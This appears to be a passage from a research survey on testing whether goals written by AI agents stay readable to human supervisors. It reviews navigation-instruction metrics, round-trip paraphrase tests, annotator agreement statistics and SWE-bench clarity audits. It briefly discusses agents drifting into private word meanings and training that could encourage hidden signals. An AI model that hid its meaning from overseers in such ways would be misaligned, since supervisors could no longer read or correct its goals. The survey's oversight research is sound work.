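When whole systems were compared, SPICE was the only measure clearly related to human performance, and only when performance included how directly people reached the goal. With nine systems, the confidence intervals for plain success are too wide to support a conclusion. BLEU gave EnvDrop's instructions an average score of 24.5 and the new human instructions 9.9, although people succeeded far more often with the human ones. BERTScore also ranked EnvDrop higher. Length probably explains part of this, because the reference instructions were about as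 short as EnvDrop's and the new human ones were twice as long. SPICE ranked the human instructions higher, but only by 21.0 to 20.2.

*Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (June 2025) still assessed the wording of its instructions with BLEU and three similar scores that Zhao and colleagues had found ineffective.

Trained agents have a different weakness in that they can miss differences between texts that affect how well people do. Wang and colleagues built a generator that first picks out landmarks along a route and then describes the way between them. In about 20,000 attempts, people did nearly as well with its text as with human text on the simpler routes, succeeding 71% of the time against 75%. On longer and more winding routes, they succeeded 62% of the time with the generated text and 78% with the human text. A navigation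 agent showed almost no gap on those harder routes, succeeding 55.7% of the time with the generated text and 56.5% with the human text.

*VTInstructor* (2026) reports that a fixed navigation agent succeeded 63.3% of the time with generated instructions and 61.6% with human-written ones. The paper cautions that results from a single agent can't show that the generated instructions are better. They also can't show that people would find the two equally easy to follow. In *GROKE* (2026), a language model navigated streets using written instructions. Its success on 100 of them had a correlation of only about 0.29 with people's judgements of whether the instructions were navigable.

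### Judging a goal without carrying it out

Many studies ask people what they think of a text instead of having them act on it. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant of these to goals. The study asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom, such as throwing balls into a bin, and turned 98 of these games into programs that compute a score from a player's actions. A model then generated new programs. Some resembled a human game in overall structure, and others combined elements in ways that no participant had.

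One hundred raters read games from all three groups without knowing which group each game came from, and produced 892 evaluations. They explained each game in their own words, gave a short overall impression, and answered seven questions on five-point scales: how confident they were that they understood the game, how fun it would be to play, how fun it would be to watch, how much it would help someone learn to use the simulated room, how difficult it was, how creative it was, and how human-like it seemed.

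Raters were about equally confident that they understood the human games and the generated games that resembled them. They were less confident about the generated games with no human counterpart, which they also found less human-like and less fun. Agreement between raters was fairly low, so Davidson and colleagues used a statistical model that accounted for differences between raters and between games.

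The first question measures confidence, which can be high even when understanding is poor. Someone who reads "put the sliced apple in the fridge" has no reason to doubt that they understand the goal, even if the reward is for the potato. GPT-4 also translated every program into English, including the human games, so the translation could have made a generated game clearer. The results are therefore better evidence of whether the goals made sense than of whether an agent can express them.

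The same materials could have been used to test whether people can carry out the goals. The programs can score recorded play, so a researcher could give people the English description, let them play, and run the program on what they did. A researcher could also test the raters' comprehension by comparing their explanations with the program.

In other studies, people judged whether an instruction would work. In *Can LLMs Generate Human-Like Wayfinding Instructions?* (2024), people watched a video of a route and then read a generated instruction for it, and 73.3% believed an agent could reach the right room by following it. In *Language-Conditioned World Modeling for Visual Navigation* (2026), three people rated each of 640 instructions after watching a video of the route and seeing it on a map. The ratings averaged 5.2 out of 6 across five scales, including fluency and landmark accuracy.

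These raters already knew the answer, so they were good at spotting false statements, such as a landmark that isn't there, but poor at spotting missing information. Wang and colleagues give "Leave the room" as a typical failure of their own generator, because the room may have several exits, but it seems fine to someone who has just watched which door the route goes through. Similarly, someone who knows that the reward is for moving the knife might accept "tidy the kitchen" as a reasonable description. Readers should therefore give their interpretation before they learn the agent's goal.

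A stricter test is to have people find mistakes. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) gave people plans written by a language model, some containing errors, and let them inspect and correct the plans. A supervisor reading an agent's subgoals has much the same job. The study recorded whether people solved the task, how complete the final plan was, how long they took and how heavy the workload felt. This method takes a lot of time, as the in-person sessions lasted from 70 to 171 minutes.

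### When a language model carries out the subgoals

In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (March 2026), Aghzal, Stein and Yao tested how well web agents can carry out different kinds of subgoals. They took 104 tasks on live sites, such as finding the deals available for a particular amusement park, and compared three plans for each: one based on steps that experts had marked as essential, one that a language model wrote in ordinary English, and one that it wrote in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A small model, GPT-5 nano, tried to carry out every plan and judged whether each subgoal had succeeded. The researchers agreed with 82% of the 50 subgoal judgements they checked and 86% of the 50 whole-task judgements.

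The expert-based plans worked best. The PDDL plans did slightly worse, and the English plans did worse still. The English plans were also the longest, averaging 5.5 subgoals, compared with 4.4 for the PDDL plans and 3.0 for the expert-based plans. But even with the expert-based plans, the executor completed every subgoal in only 38.5% of cases and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks.

Unclear wording can't explain most of those failures. In one example, the subgoal was to select "Great Escape Park", which anyone could have read, but the executor repeatedly failed to operate the menu. The results also depended heavily on the executor. With the same expert-based plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%. Stronger models would presumably do better with the same text. An executability score from a machine is therefore only useful for comparing goals that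 the same executor attempts.

Plans can also become easier for an agent to carry out while becoming less like human plans. After a failed attempt, the model could write a new plan using what it had learned about the site. The new plans worked considerably better, but the share of English steps that matched any step in the human plan fell from 70.6% to 65.0%. This drop is not evidence of drift, because nobody was training the model and a step can differ from the experts' and still be clear. But it does mean that an agent may do better with subgoals people would not have chosen, and Aghzal and colleagues had no human readers to judge whether those subgoals were harder to follow.

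The choice of human-written text also affects how machines perform. In *Robots Ask the Way* (2026), 20 people gave simpler directions to a robot that normally received detailed ones from a language model. The robot found its target in 72% of episodes with the human directions and 78% with the model's, but it completed slightly more episodes overall with the human directions (23% against 20%). Researchers who compare an executor's success on its instructor's goals and on human-written goals should therefore match the two sets of goals for detail, so that they don't mistake a difference in style for a private code.

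### When success in execution is misleading

People are good at making sense of bad text, which can make a goal look more readable than it is. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, people still reached the destination in more than half of attempts after a computer had swapped the names of objects and rooms in their instructions. The study had no group without instructions, so some of these successes may have been luck. But people could also use the layout of the building and ignore details that made no sense.

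How easily people can make this kind of repair depends on their surroundings. Suppose the goal is "put the sliced apple in the fridge", but the agent's test rewards putting a potato there. If the kitchen contains only a potato, a helpful person will probably put it in the fridge and pass. If both foods are on the counter, the same person will choose the apple and fail. An execution study should therefore use situations where people can carry out either the literal goal or the rewarded one. It should also record time, extra actions and whether people thought the goal contained a mistake, because repair often affects these measures before it affects the success rate.

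The opposite problem arises when a goal is clear but people lack the skill to achieve it. Most people know what "cut the potato into two-millimetre strips" means, but most would fail a strict test. They would also fail with a human-written version, so the researcher would learn nothing about the wording by comparing the two. Instead, the researcher can return to a comprehension test, showing people recordings of several attempts, including one with strips that are too thick, and asking which attempt achieved the goal.

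## Does the goal survive being rephrased and turned back?

A round-trip test can run without people, unlike an execution study, which needs a person for every attempt. A researcher turns the goal into another form, turns it back, and checks how much of the meaning is preserved, which is called the goal's round-trip consistency. Most of the evidence on whether the method works comes from translation and computer code, so any conclusion about how well it works for goals is an inference.

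### Three round trips

| Round trip | First leg | Second leg | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| text to paraphrase to text | a person or model rewords the goal, or translates it into another language | someone who sees only the new wording turns it back into a plain goal | the original goal and the returned goal |
| text to behaviour to description | the agent's executor carries out the goal | an observer who sees only a recording writes down what the agent achieved | the original goal and the observer's description |
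| text to program to text | a person or model writes a program that tests for the goal | someone who sees only the program describes it in words | the original goal and the new description |

Only the behaviour round trip involves the agent, which matters when words have changed their meaning. Suppose the goal is "put the sliced apple in the fridge" but the reward is for the potato. A paraphraser writes "place the cut apple in the refrigerator", the second person turns that back into the original sentence, and the score is perfect. The program round trip also succeeds, because the program tests for an apple. But in the behaviour round trip, the executor puts a potato in the fridge and the observer writes "potato", which doesn't match the goal.

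The observer has to be outside the agent, as LMA3's relabeler was. If the instructor described the recording, it would mislabel the potato as an apple again, and the two errors would cancel out. An executor's mistake can also cause a mismatch.

If the agent's reward test is itself a program, the researcher can start the round trip from that program. Someone else writes a new program from the agent's description alone, and both programs run on the same recordings. If they classify different attempts as successful, the description has not conveyed the test, so this version would flag the apple goal. Even well-written goals may lose some of their meaning in the round trip. Davidson and colleagues translated people's games into programs by hand, and they consider it unlikely that the translation kept everything.

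### Scoring what comes back

The simplest score is word overlap. "Place the cut potato inside the refrigerator" means the same as "put the sliced potato in the fridge" but shares only three of its seven words. "Put the sliced apple in the fridge" shares six, although it describes a different goal.

Overlap is also uninformative when most of a text stays the same. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, had two models describe changes to computer code and then recreate them from their own descriptions. The larger model reproduced the change exactly in 12.9% of cases and the smaller one in 5.2%, but their BLEU scores were almost equal (73.7 and 72.3).

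Embedding similarity copes better with synonyms. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two lists. It is 1 when they point in the same direction. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to get similar numbers, and potatoes and apples both occur near knives, peelers and bowls. Suppose that an embedding had just three numbers, for cutting, for food, and for which food it is. (Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, without such neat meanings.)

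| Text | Invented embedding | Cosine with "slice the potato" |
|---|---|---|
| slice the potato | (6, 6, 1) | 1.00 |
| slice the apple | (6, 6, −1) | 0.97 |
| cut the potato into thin pieces | (7, 3, 1) | 0.93 |

The second cosine is (36 + 36 − 1) / 73. The two "slice" goals are nearly the same, so the one difference that matters hardly affects the score. The correct paraphrase scores lower because more of its words are about cutting.

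Filters used in practice can let many changed goals through. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, kept a paraphrase of a robot instruction only if its embedding was close enough to the original's and a language model classified the two as equivalent. One of the researchers then read 240 of the paraphrases that had passed and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task. That is a high rate for text that had passed two checks, though it rests on one person's judgement.

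Entailment is a stricter test. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The researcher rewrites each goal as a statement about the outcome, such as "the sliced potato is in the fridge", and asks a person or a model whether the original and returned statements entail each other. If only the original entails the other, as when the returned statement is "some food is in the fridge", the round trip lost detail. If only the returned statement entails the other, as with "the sliced potato is in a bowl in the fridge", it added detail. If neither entails the other, the goal has changed.

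A judge can also give a grade. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had language models translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back. The researchers wrote out the meaning that had to survive for all but the simplest sentences. Three small models then graded each result from 1, for a meaning that was missing or reversed, to 5, for one that was intact. If "raining cats and dogs" comes back as "raining heavily", it gets a 5. On 300 round trips, the models' average grade correlated at 0.78 with the average from three professional annotators. For an agent's goal, the researcher could write out the reward condition as the meaning that has to survive. "Tidy the kitchen" would then get a low grade even if it came back word for word, because it doesn't state the reward condition.

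### Picking the goal out of ten

Another way to score a round trip is to show a reader the returned text along with ten candidate goals, one of which is the original. Someone who guesses will be right 10% of the time. Suppose the original is "put the sliced potato in the fridge" and the other nine are:

- put the whole potato in the fridge
- put the sliced apple in the fridge
- put the sliced carrot in the fridge
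- put the knife in the fridge
- put the sliced potato in the cupboard
- put the sliced potato on the plate
- slice the potato
- put the knife in the drawer
- open the fridge

If several candidates fit the returned text, the reader has to guess among them. The last column uses the same correction for guessing as the comprehension test.

| Returned text | Candidates that fit | Expected success | Corrected for guessing |
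|---|---|---|---|
| place the cut potato in the refrigerator | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| put the potato in the fridge | 2 | 50% | 0.44 |
| put some sliced food in the fridge | 3 | 33% | 0.26 |
| put something in the fridge | 5 | 20% | 0.11 |
| do something in the kitchen | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| put the sliced apple in the fridge | 1, the wrong one | 0% | −0.11 |

This score penalises the mistake that embedding similarity misses, but its difficulty depends on the wrong answers. If the other nine goals were all about knives and drawers, even "put something in the fridge" would score 100%.

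### The dispute over round-trip translation

Users of early online translators often judged them by translating a sentence into another language and back. Somers (2005) tested this method in *Round-Trip Translation*. He ran four texts of about 100 sentences each through five free systems, scoring each forward translation against a human one and each round trip against the original text. The two sets of BLEU scores correlated at −0.04. In a second experiment, with three easy texts and three hard ones, the correlation was −0.31. Another word-matching score did better, at about 0.6 in both experiments, but Somers considered that too weak to be useful.

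His examples show that the scores can mislead in both directions. One system turned "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese "melharuco para o tat" and then back into "tit for tat", so a good score can hide a bad translation. Another sentence became acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page", which shows that translating back can by itself cause a bad score. Somers also had doubts about his scores because they reward matching words even when the sentence makes no sense, and he wanted to repeat the work with human ratings.

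*Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the poor results to copying. Older systems passed unknown words through unchanged, which makes the forward translation worse but guarantees that those words match the original when translated back. The researchers trained such systems for six language directions and found that forward and round-trip scores had correlations between −0.90 and −1.00. When the systems dropped unknown words instead, the correlations rose to between 0.99 and 1.00. Those figures probably exaggerate the improvement, because rank correlations rose less, from between −0.40 and 0.20 to between 0.20 and 1.00.

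*Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) and *Quality Estimation Using Round-trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings* (2021) changed the scoring to compare the original and returned sentences by meaning instead of by shared words.

Results for current language models are more favourable. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, found that round-trip scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with ratings from users of a public comparison site. That comparison covered only six models, two variants each of three systems. It also ranked whole models, so it doesn't show that a round trip can identify a single bad translation, which is closer to what a supervisor reading one goal needs.

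Copying would be a serious problem when testing goals, because a paraphraser that repeats its input gives a perfect score even to an unreadable goal such as "xq7". The researcher can reject paraphrases that reuse the goal's main words and use a different model to turn the paraphrase back into a goal. Zhuo and colleagues similarly used several translation systems to check one another, which exposed those that relied on copying.

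### Evidence from code

Code has an advantage over translation, because a program can check the result. In the main experiment by Allamanis and colleagues, a model described a piece of code in at most 128 characters and then wrote new code from that description. The round trip succeeded if the new code passed the original's tests. Across seven models, the success rate correlated at 0.96 with each model's score on a standard programming benchmark, and the result was the same on a second benchmark.

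Sometimes the surrounding code makes the missing piece obvious, so the model can succeed even with a useless description. To account for this, the researchers replaced the description with "TODO: Implement." and subtracted the resulting success rate from the rate with the original description. They call the difference the *forward lift*.

| Model | Success with the description | Success without it | Forward lift (points) |
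|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano 2 | 18.9% | 15.2% | 3.7 |
| PaLM 2-S* | 18.3% | 8.5% | 9.8 |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 40.2% | 9.8% | 30.4 |

The first two models have almost the same round-trip score, but the second model's descriptions contributed much more. For goals, "do something useful" could serve as the empty description, much like the comparison group that sees no goal in a comprehension test.

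Allamanis and colleagues used the same model for both directions of the round trip, to measure that model rather than how well two models understood each other. Readability depends on how well the reader understands the writer, so the reader should be a person or an unrelated model. Allamanis and colleagues also warn that a model trained to raise its round-trip score could learn to recite its input, and such training can also encourage hidden signals.

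### Vague goals and weak paraphrasers

An agent that wrote vaguer goals would score better, because a vague goal has fewer details to lose. Suppose rephrasing a goal and turning it back each preserve any given detail with probability 0.95, independently of the others. "Tidy the kitchen" has two details (the action and the place), so it survives both steps with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%. "Put the sliced potato in the fridge" has four (the action, the slicing, the food and the place), so it survives with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%.

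A weak paraphraser or a difficult intermediate language lowers the scores of even clear goals. In the tests by Skorobogat and colleagues, each text passed through four languages before returning to English. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced an acceptable result 97% of the time when all four languages were widely used, but only 59% of the time on African and South American routes. Some losses come from the language itself. *SemMT* (2020) points out that Chinese and Japanese nouns can have the same form in the singular and plural, so "put the potatoes in the fridge" might come back as "put the potato in the fridge". Sending human-written goals through the same round trip shows how much of the loss is due to the route.

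Translation can remove ambiguity from a goal. "Put the potato on the plate in the fridge" has two readings, and a translator usually has to choose one. The returned goal may then be clearer than the original, and if the translator happened to choose the agent's meaning, the score will be perfect. Burkert and colleagues left deliberately ambiguous sentences out of their test because translation forces a choice. Translation might also repair a scrambled goal, although Skorobogat and colleagues found that current models reproduce awkward phrasing when the prompt asks for a faithful translation.

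### Giving the agent the paraphrase

A different test is to give the paraphrase to the executor and see whether it does the same thing. This measures whether the agent responds to the goal's meaning or to its particular words, whereas the round trips through paraphrases and programs measure whether an outsider can preserve that meaning. LMA3's dictionary would fail the paraphrase-behaviour test completely, because a reworded goal is a different key, even though most of LMA3's goals are easy to read.

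Many robot models are sensitive to wording. Li and colleagues tested models that turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. Each had learned one set of ten simulated tasks, with one fixed sentence per task, except π0.5, whose released version covered several sets. On one set, an older model, OpenVLA, succeeded 85.6% of the time with the original sentences and 47.6% with a paraphrase. The drop was just as clear when the researchers counted only paraphrases the human reader had accepted.

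Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found even larger effects from small changes. In one simulated kitchen task, π0.5 always succeeded with "fire up the stove" but only 6% of the time with "turn on the stove". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 points. Deliberately convoluted wording lowered it by 50 points on tasks the model was trained on but made no measurable difference on other tasks, which suggests that the model had memorised familiar phrases.

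People would understand "turn on the stove", so failure on this test shows that the agent understands the words more narrowly than a person does, not that the goal is unreadable. Watts and Cui had a language model turn such results into 10 to 20 rules, for example to keep "plate" and avoid "dish". Rewriting instructions by these rules raised the success of a related model, π0, by 16% to 27% in relative terms on twelve new tasks. A supervisor could use rules like these as a partial guide to how the agent uses words.

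Passing the test can be misleading too, because an agent that ignores its instructions will behave the same under any paraphrase. In *Colosseum V2* (2026), paraphrases changed the success of a model called ACT by less than 1%, while the success of another model, π0.5, fell by 19% with one robot arm and 24% with two. The researchers suspect that ACT ignores language.

Li and colleagues separated the two explanations by giving each model the instruction for a different task while keeping the scene and the test for success the same. The share of success that needs the instruction is then

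(success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction.

For OpenVLA on the first set of tasks, this is (85.6 − 2.4) / 85.6, or 97%.

| Model | Set of tasks | Success that needs the instruction | Change with a paraphrase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 97% | −38.0 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 100% | −36.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100% | −10.4 |
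| π0.5 | Goal | 100% | −7.2 |
| π0.5 | Object | 67% | +1.0 |

On the Object tasks, OpenVLA-OFT still fetched the right item 96% of the time when the instruction named the wrong one, so a paraphrase could hardly have lowered its success rate. The Goal results are more informative because all three models depended completely on the instruction there. The two newer models still followed most paraphrases.

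The choice of paraphrases also matters. Li and colleagues' paraphrases, which were meant to preserve every reference to an object, lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score on the Goal tasks by about 10 points. The paraphrases in another benchmark, LIBERO-Para, also vary the names of objects, and they lowered its score by about 33 points. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) compared a range of robot models on LIBERO-Para and found success rates from 51% to 82%.

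Paraphrases can detect semantic drift only if they replace the names of objects. If an executor has learned that "apple" means the potato, "place the cut apple in the refrigerator" will probably still lead it to the potato, and the executor will pass the test. "Put the sliced fruit in the fridge" might lead it to the real apple and reveal the drift.

An agent can also fail after it has understood the words. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a version of the candidate test for behaviour, which checks whether the movements under a paraphrase are closest to those for the correct original instruction. In another experiment, replacing one internal feature removed 96.8% of the difference in movements and raised success from 60% to 96%. The researchers conclude that the language part of the model had passed on the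 correct task and the part controlling movement had mishandled it.

Training can remove much of this sensitivity. When Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on 210 paraphrases, the loss from rewording disappeared, while the same amount of training on the original sentences left a loss of 32 points. The improvement did not come from ignoring the instruction, because 97% of the model's success still depended on it.

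### Translating a code that agents invented

If an agent's messages are no longer in English, a researcher can try to translate them. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, did this without any examples of messages matched with English. One agent looked at a photograph and sent six symbols from a set of 64, and another had to pick that photograph out of ten. The trained pairs of agents succeeded 71% to 80% of the time, depending on how similar the photographs were, compared with 14% for random messages.

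The translation system learned from two separate collections, the agents' messages and English captions of photographs. It was trained partly by back-translation, in which the system translates a caption into the agents' code and learns to recover the caption from the result, then does the same starting from the agents' messages. Levy and colleagues checked the translations against human captions of the photographs the agents had seen. The translations usually captured the main objects but missed finer details. A translated goal might therefore mention the potato and the fridge but not whether to slice the potato first.

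Levy and colleagues also found that separate runs of the same game produced different codes, so a researcher would probably need a new translator for each agent. Even when an agent still uses English words, back-translation can't detect a balanced swap of "apple" and "potato", so training wouldn't teach the translator to swap them back. The KL divergence between whole collections of goals has the same weakness.

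## Do annotators agree on what the goal asks for?

Each leg of a round trip depends on how one person or model interprets a goal. To find out whether different readers interpret it the same way, a researcher can ask several people, called annotators or judges, whether particular behaviours satisfy the goal, and measure how often their answers match. This is a better question than whether the goal is clear.

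Suppose the goal is "tidy the kitchen". The researcher collects 100 recordings of an agent in the kitchen and asks each judge whether the agent achieved the goal in each recording. Some recordings should be borderline, such as one where the agent puts the knife away but leaves peelings on the counter. The judges work separately and don't see the agent's own verdicts.

Two annotators may both call the goal "tidy the kitchen" clear, even though only one of them thinks it requires clearing up the peelings. Their verdicts on a recording in which the agent doesn't clear up the peelings would differ, showing which detail the goal leaves out. The researcher can also run the agent's own test for success on the same recordings and compare the results with the annotators' verdicts.

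### Correcting for chance

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of behaviours on which two judges give the same answer. Suppose they answer as follows for the 100 recordings:

| | Judge B says yes | Judge B says no |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A says yes | 40 | 20 |
| Judge A says no | 10 | 30 |

They agree on 70%, but some of that would happen by chance. Judge A says yes 60% of the time and judge B 50% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes to 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the recordings and no to 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so they would agree on half. Cohen's kappa measures how far they exceed that:

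κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Kappa here is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. With only 100 recordings, the 95% interval for this kappa is roughly 0.22 to 0.58.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

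where D_o is the observed share of disagreements and D_e is the share expected if all the answers went into one pool and the researcher paired them at random. The two judges gave 110 yes answers and 90 no answers, so D_e is 2 × 110 × 90 / (200 × 199), or about 0.497. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.30 / 0.497, which is also about 0.40. Unlike Cohen's kappa, alpha works with any number of judges, and with gaps where a judge skipped a recording. It can also handle graded answers, counting a small difference as less serious than a large one.

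A common rule of thumb treats an alpha below about 0.67 as poor and one of at least 0.80 as substantial. These thresholds are meant for deciding whether to trust a set of labels, and they don't mark the point at which a goal becomes readable.

### When nearly every behaviour succeeds

Now suppose that both judges say yes to 90 recordings and split on the other ten, with each judge saying yes to five of them. Agreement rises to 90%. But each judge says yes 95% of the time, so the expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, and kappa is about −0.05.

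This is the prevalence problem, in which kappa can be very low when one answer is much more common than the other. In *SPICE*, Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2025) preferred alpha partly because they considered it better suited to unbalanced data. Alpha doesn't help in this example, where it is also about −0.05.

The low kappa partly reflects the fact that the judges never agreed that an attempt had failed, so there is no evidence that they share the same idea of failure. But it is not evidence that the goal is unclear, because kappa also depends on how many of the behaviours satisfy the goal. Two judges who are each right 95% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, would have a kappa of about 0.81 if half of the behaviours satisfied the goal, but only about 0.45 if 95% did.

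Kappa can be close to zero or undefined even when raters agree, if nearly every item gets the same rating. Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, had two people mark the kinds of information in 500 software problem reports. The two agreed 96.6% of the time on whether a report contained a summary, but kappa was close to zero because nearly every report had one. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), both raters gave every one of the 11 items the same score on one scale. Kappa was undefined because expected agreement was 100%, which made the formula divide zero by zero.

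The best precaution is to choose recordings so that roughly half seem likely to satisfy the goal. The researcher can also report agreement on each answer separately. For "no", this is

2 × (both say no) / (2 × (both say no) + splits).

Agreement on "no" is 67% in the first example and 0% in the second, while agreement on "yes" is 73% and 95%. Reporting both figures also shows which goals are so vague that almost any behaviour satisfies them, since the judges will agree on many successes and hardly any failures.

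### What happens when people judge clarity

The largest body of evidence on judging clarity comes from SWE-bench, a set of tasks for coding agents. Each task takes its description from a problem report about a piece of open-source software, and automatic tests check whether the agent has fixed the problem. A task, like an agent's goal, pairs a description with a test that the reader doesn't see.

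OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks. Three developers rated each description from 0 (well specified) to 3 (almost impossible to understand without more information), and a rating of 2 or 3 counted as underspecified. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three ratings, so one rating of 2 or 3 was enough to reject a task. Under that rule, 38.3% of the descriptions were underspecified.

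People wrote all of these descriptions, so the figure shows that human goals can be unclear too. However, it depends heavily on the one-objection rule. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reanalyzed the same ratings and kept only the roughly 1,110 tasks on which all three developers agreed. The developers had called only about 61 of these underspecified, which is less than 4% of the original 1,699 tasks. Requiring unanimity instead of a single objection therefore cuts the share of unclear tasks about tenfold.

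Those counts imply that two developers rating the same task agreed about 77% of the time. Much of that agreement would have occurred by chance, because most descriptions received good ratings. Oliva and colleagues calculated an alpha of only 0.24 for the clarity ratings (elsewhere their paper gives 0.21).

A team of seven software engineering researchers then tried to reach better agreement. They spent a week studying OpenAI's ratings and refining the guidelines, then rated 840 tasks from a similar collection over seven weeks. Two people rated each task, and the team met at least weekly to discuss disagreements. Alpha for clarity ranged from 0.24 to 0.46, below the usual minimum. The researchers concluded that people have different ideas of what makes a task well specified.

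Judgements of clarity can be more consistent than this. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), annotators judged whether research ideas contained enough detail to be implemented, and also classified any defects. They agreed on 92% of real ideas and 96% of synthetic ones, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.92. Looking for particular defects probably gave them a more definite standard than judging clarity in general. The agreement rates and kappas together imply that the two answers were about equally common, so the prevalence problem does not arise.

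Checks on computer-generated tasks are closer to the case of an agent writing its own goals. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes MAGE, a system in which GPT-5.4 reads software manuals and writes practice tasks for an agent that operates a computer. The prompt forbids subjective instructions such as "choose any color". The researchers inspected 150 tasks for a spreadsheet, a presentation program and a word processor. They judged 93% to be things a real user might do, but only 84% to be specified well enough and possible to carry out.

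Most of the other 24 tasks were ambiguous or required a file or object that didn't exist. The study scores these faults together, so it shows only that at most 16% of tasks were ambiguous. This doesn't show that GPT-5.4 writes clearer tasks than the people whose reports became SWE-bench, because the tasks and the rules for rejecting them were very different. Yoon and colleagues don't report how often two inspectors agreed.

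### What the SWE-bench screening missed

The screening in 2024 produced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that passed all the checks. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of them, chosen because a model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited tasks. The rate for all 500 is probably lower, since the audit covered only tasks the model had trouble solving.

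According to one description, a diagram tool should read type hints, which are notes in Python code about the kind of data the code uses. A programmer could understand and satisfy this request but still fail the test, because the test also requires a function called "get_annotation", which isn't in the description.

The developers in 2024 rated both the tests and the descriptions but still missed some mismatches. The later audit had the advantage of starting from failed attempts. This is a good reason to show judges actual behaviours, including some that the agent's test rejects.

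OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks or solutions during training, and stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation after finding that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

### Judging behaviour against subgoals

The best evidence that people can agree about behaviour comes from *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 305 long computer tasks and had a language model divide them into 2,814 subgoals, which people checked and corrected. Annotators then went through recordings of agents attempting the tasks. For each step, they noted which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. A reviewer labelled the same recordings before seeing the annotator's answers.

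| Question about each step | Kappa between people |
|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 0.987 |
| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 0.940 |
| Does the step make progress? | 0.869 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 0.847 |

These values are far higher than the alpha of 0.24 for clarity in SWE-bench, but the comparison exaggerates the advantage of judging behaviour. The annotators were experienced and trained, and the organisers had already removed tasks with unclear goals. The study shows that people can apply clear subgoals consistently, but not how much agreement would fall for unclear ones. A researcher could test this by putting the rejected tasks back.

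Careful judges sometimes disagree even when the wording is clear. If an agent can't find a menu option, one judge may call the subgoal impossible while another thinks the option is in a submenu the agent hasn't opened. If the agent adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug, Wang and colleagues accept that a judge could reasonably say either that the agent made progress or that it didn't.

"Tidy the kitchen" can divide people in the same way, because they have different standards of tidiness. A researcher should therefore keep the individual answers. If six of ten judges accept a recording, a majority vote reduces this to "yes" and hides that four possible supervisors would have objected. In *IdeaAMBIG*, a senior annotator settled every disagreement. This is sensible when a benchmark needs one answer per item, but a study of readability should calculate agreement before anyone settles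 the disagreements.

### Using models as judges

Language models are much cheaper than human judges, and they score almost as well on simple questions about behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared models with people using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to yes and no answers. The strongest setting of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.3 on whether a step completed a subgoal, compared with 97.6 for people. It scored only 61.9 on whether the subgoal was possible, compared with 91.6 for people.

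GPT-5.6 Sol was too optimistic about which subgoals were possible. People considered the subgoal impossible in 15.3% of cases, while the model did so in 9.7% with no reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning. If this carries over to agents' goals, a model judge may find a plausible interpretation of a goal that most people would reject as nonsense.

Models are also poor at finding unclear descriptions. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* tested three models on 300 SWE-bench tasks, including 18 that people had unanimously called underspecified. It scored them by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of those 18 and raises few false alarms. With a plain prompt, the models scored between 25 and 50 out of 100. Coding agents that could explore the software scored at most 53. The paper's own method, which draws on lessons from earlier human ratings, scored between 52 and 65. With only 18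 unclear tasks, these scores are imprecise, but the test should have been fairly easy because it left out every task on which people disagreed.

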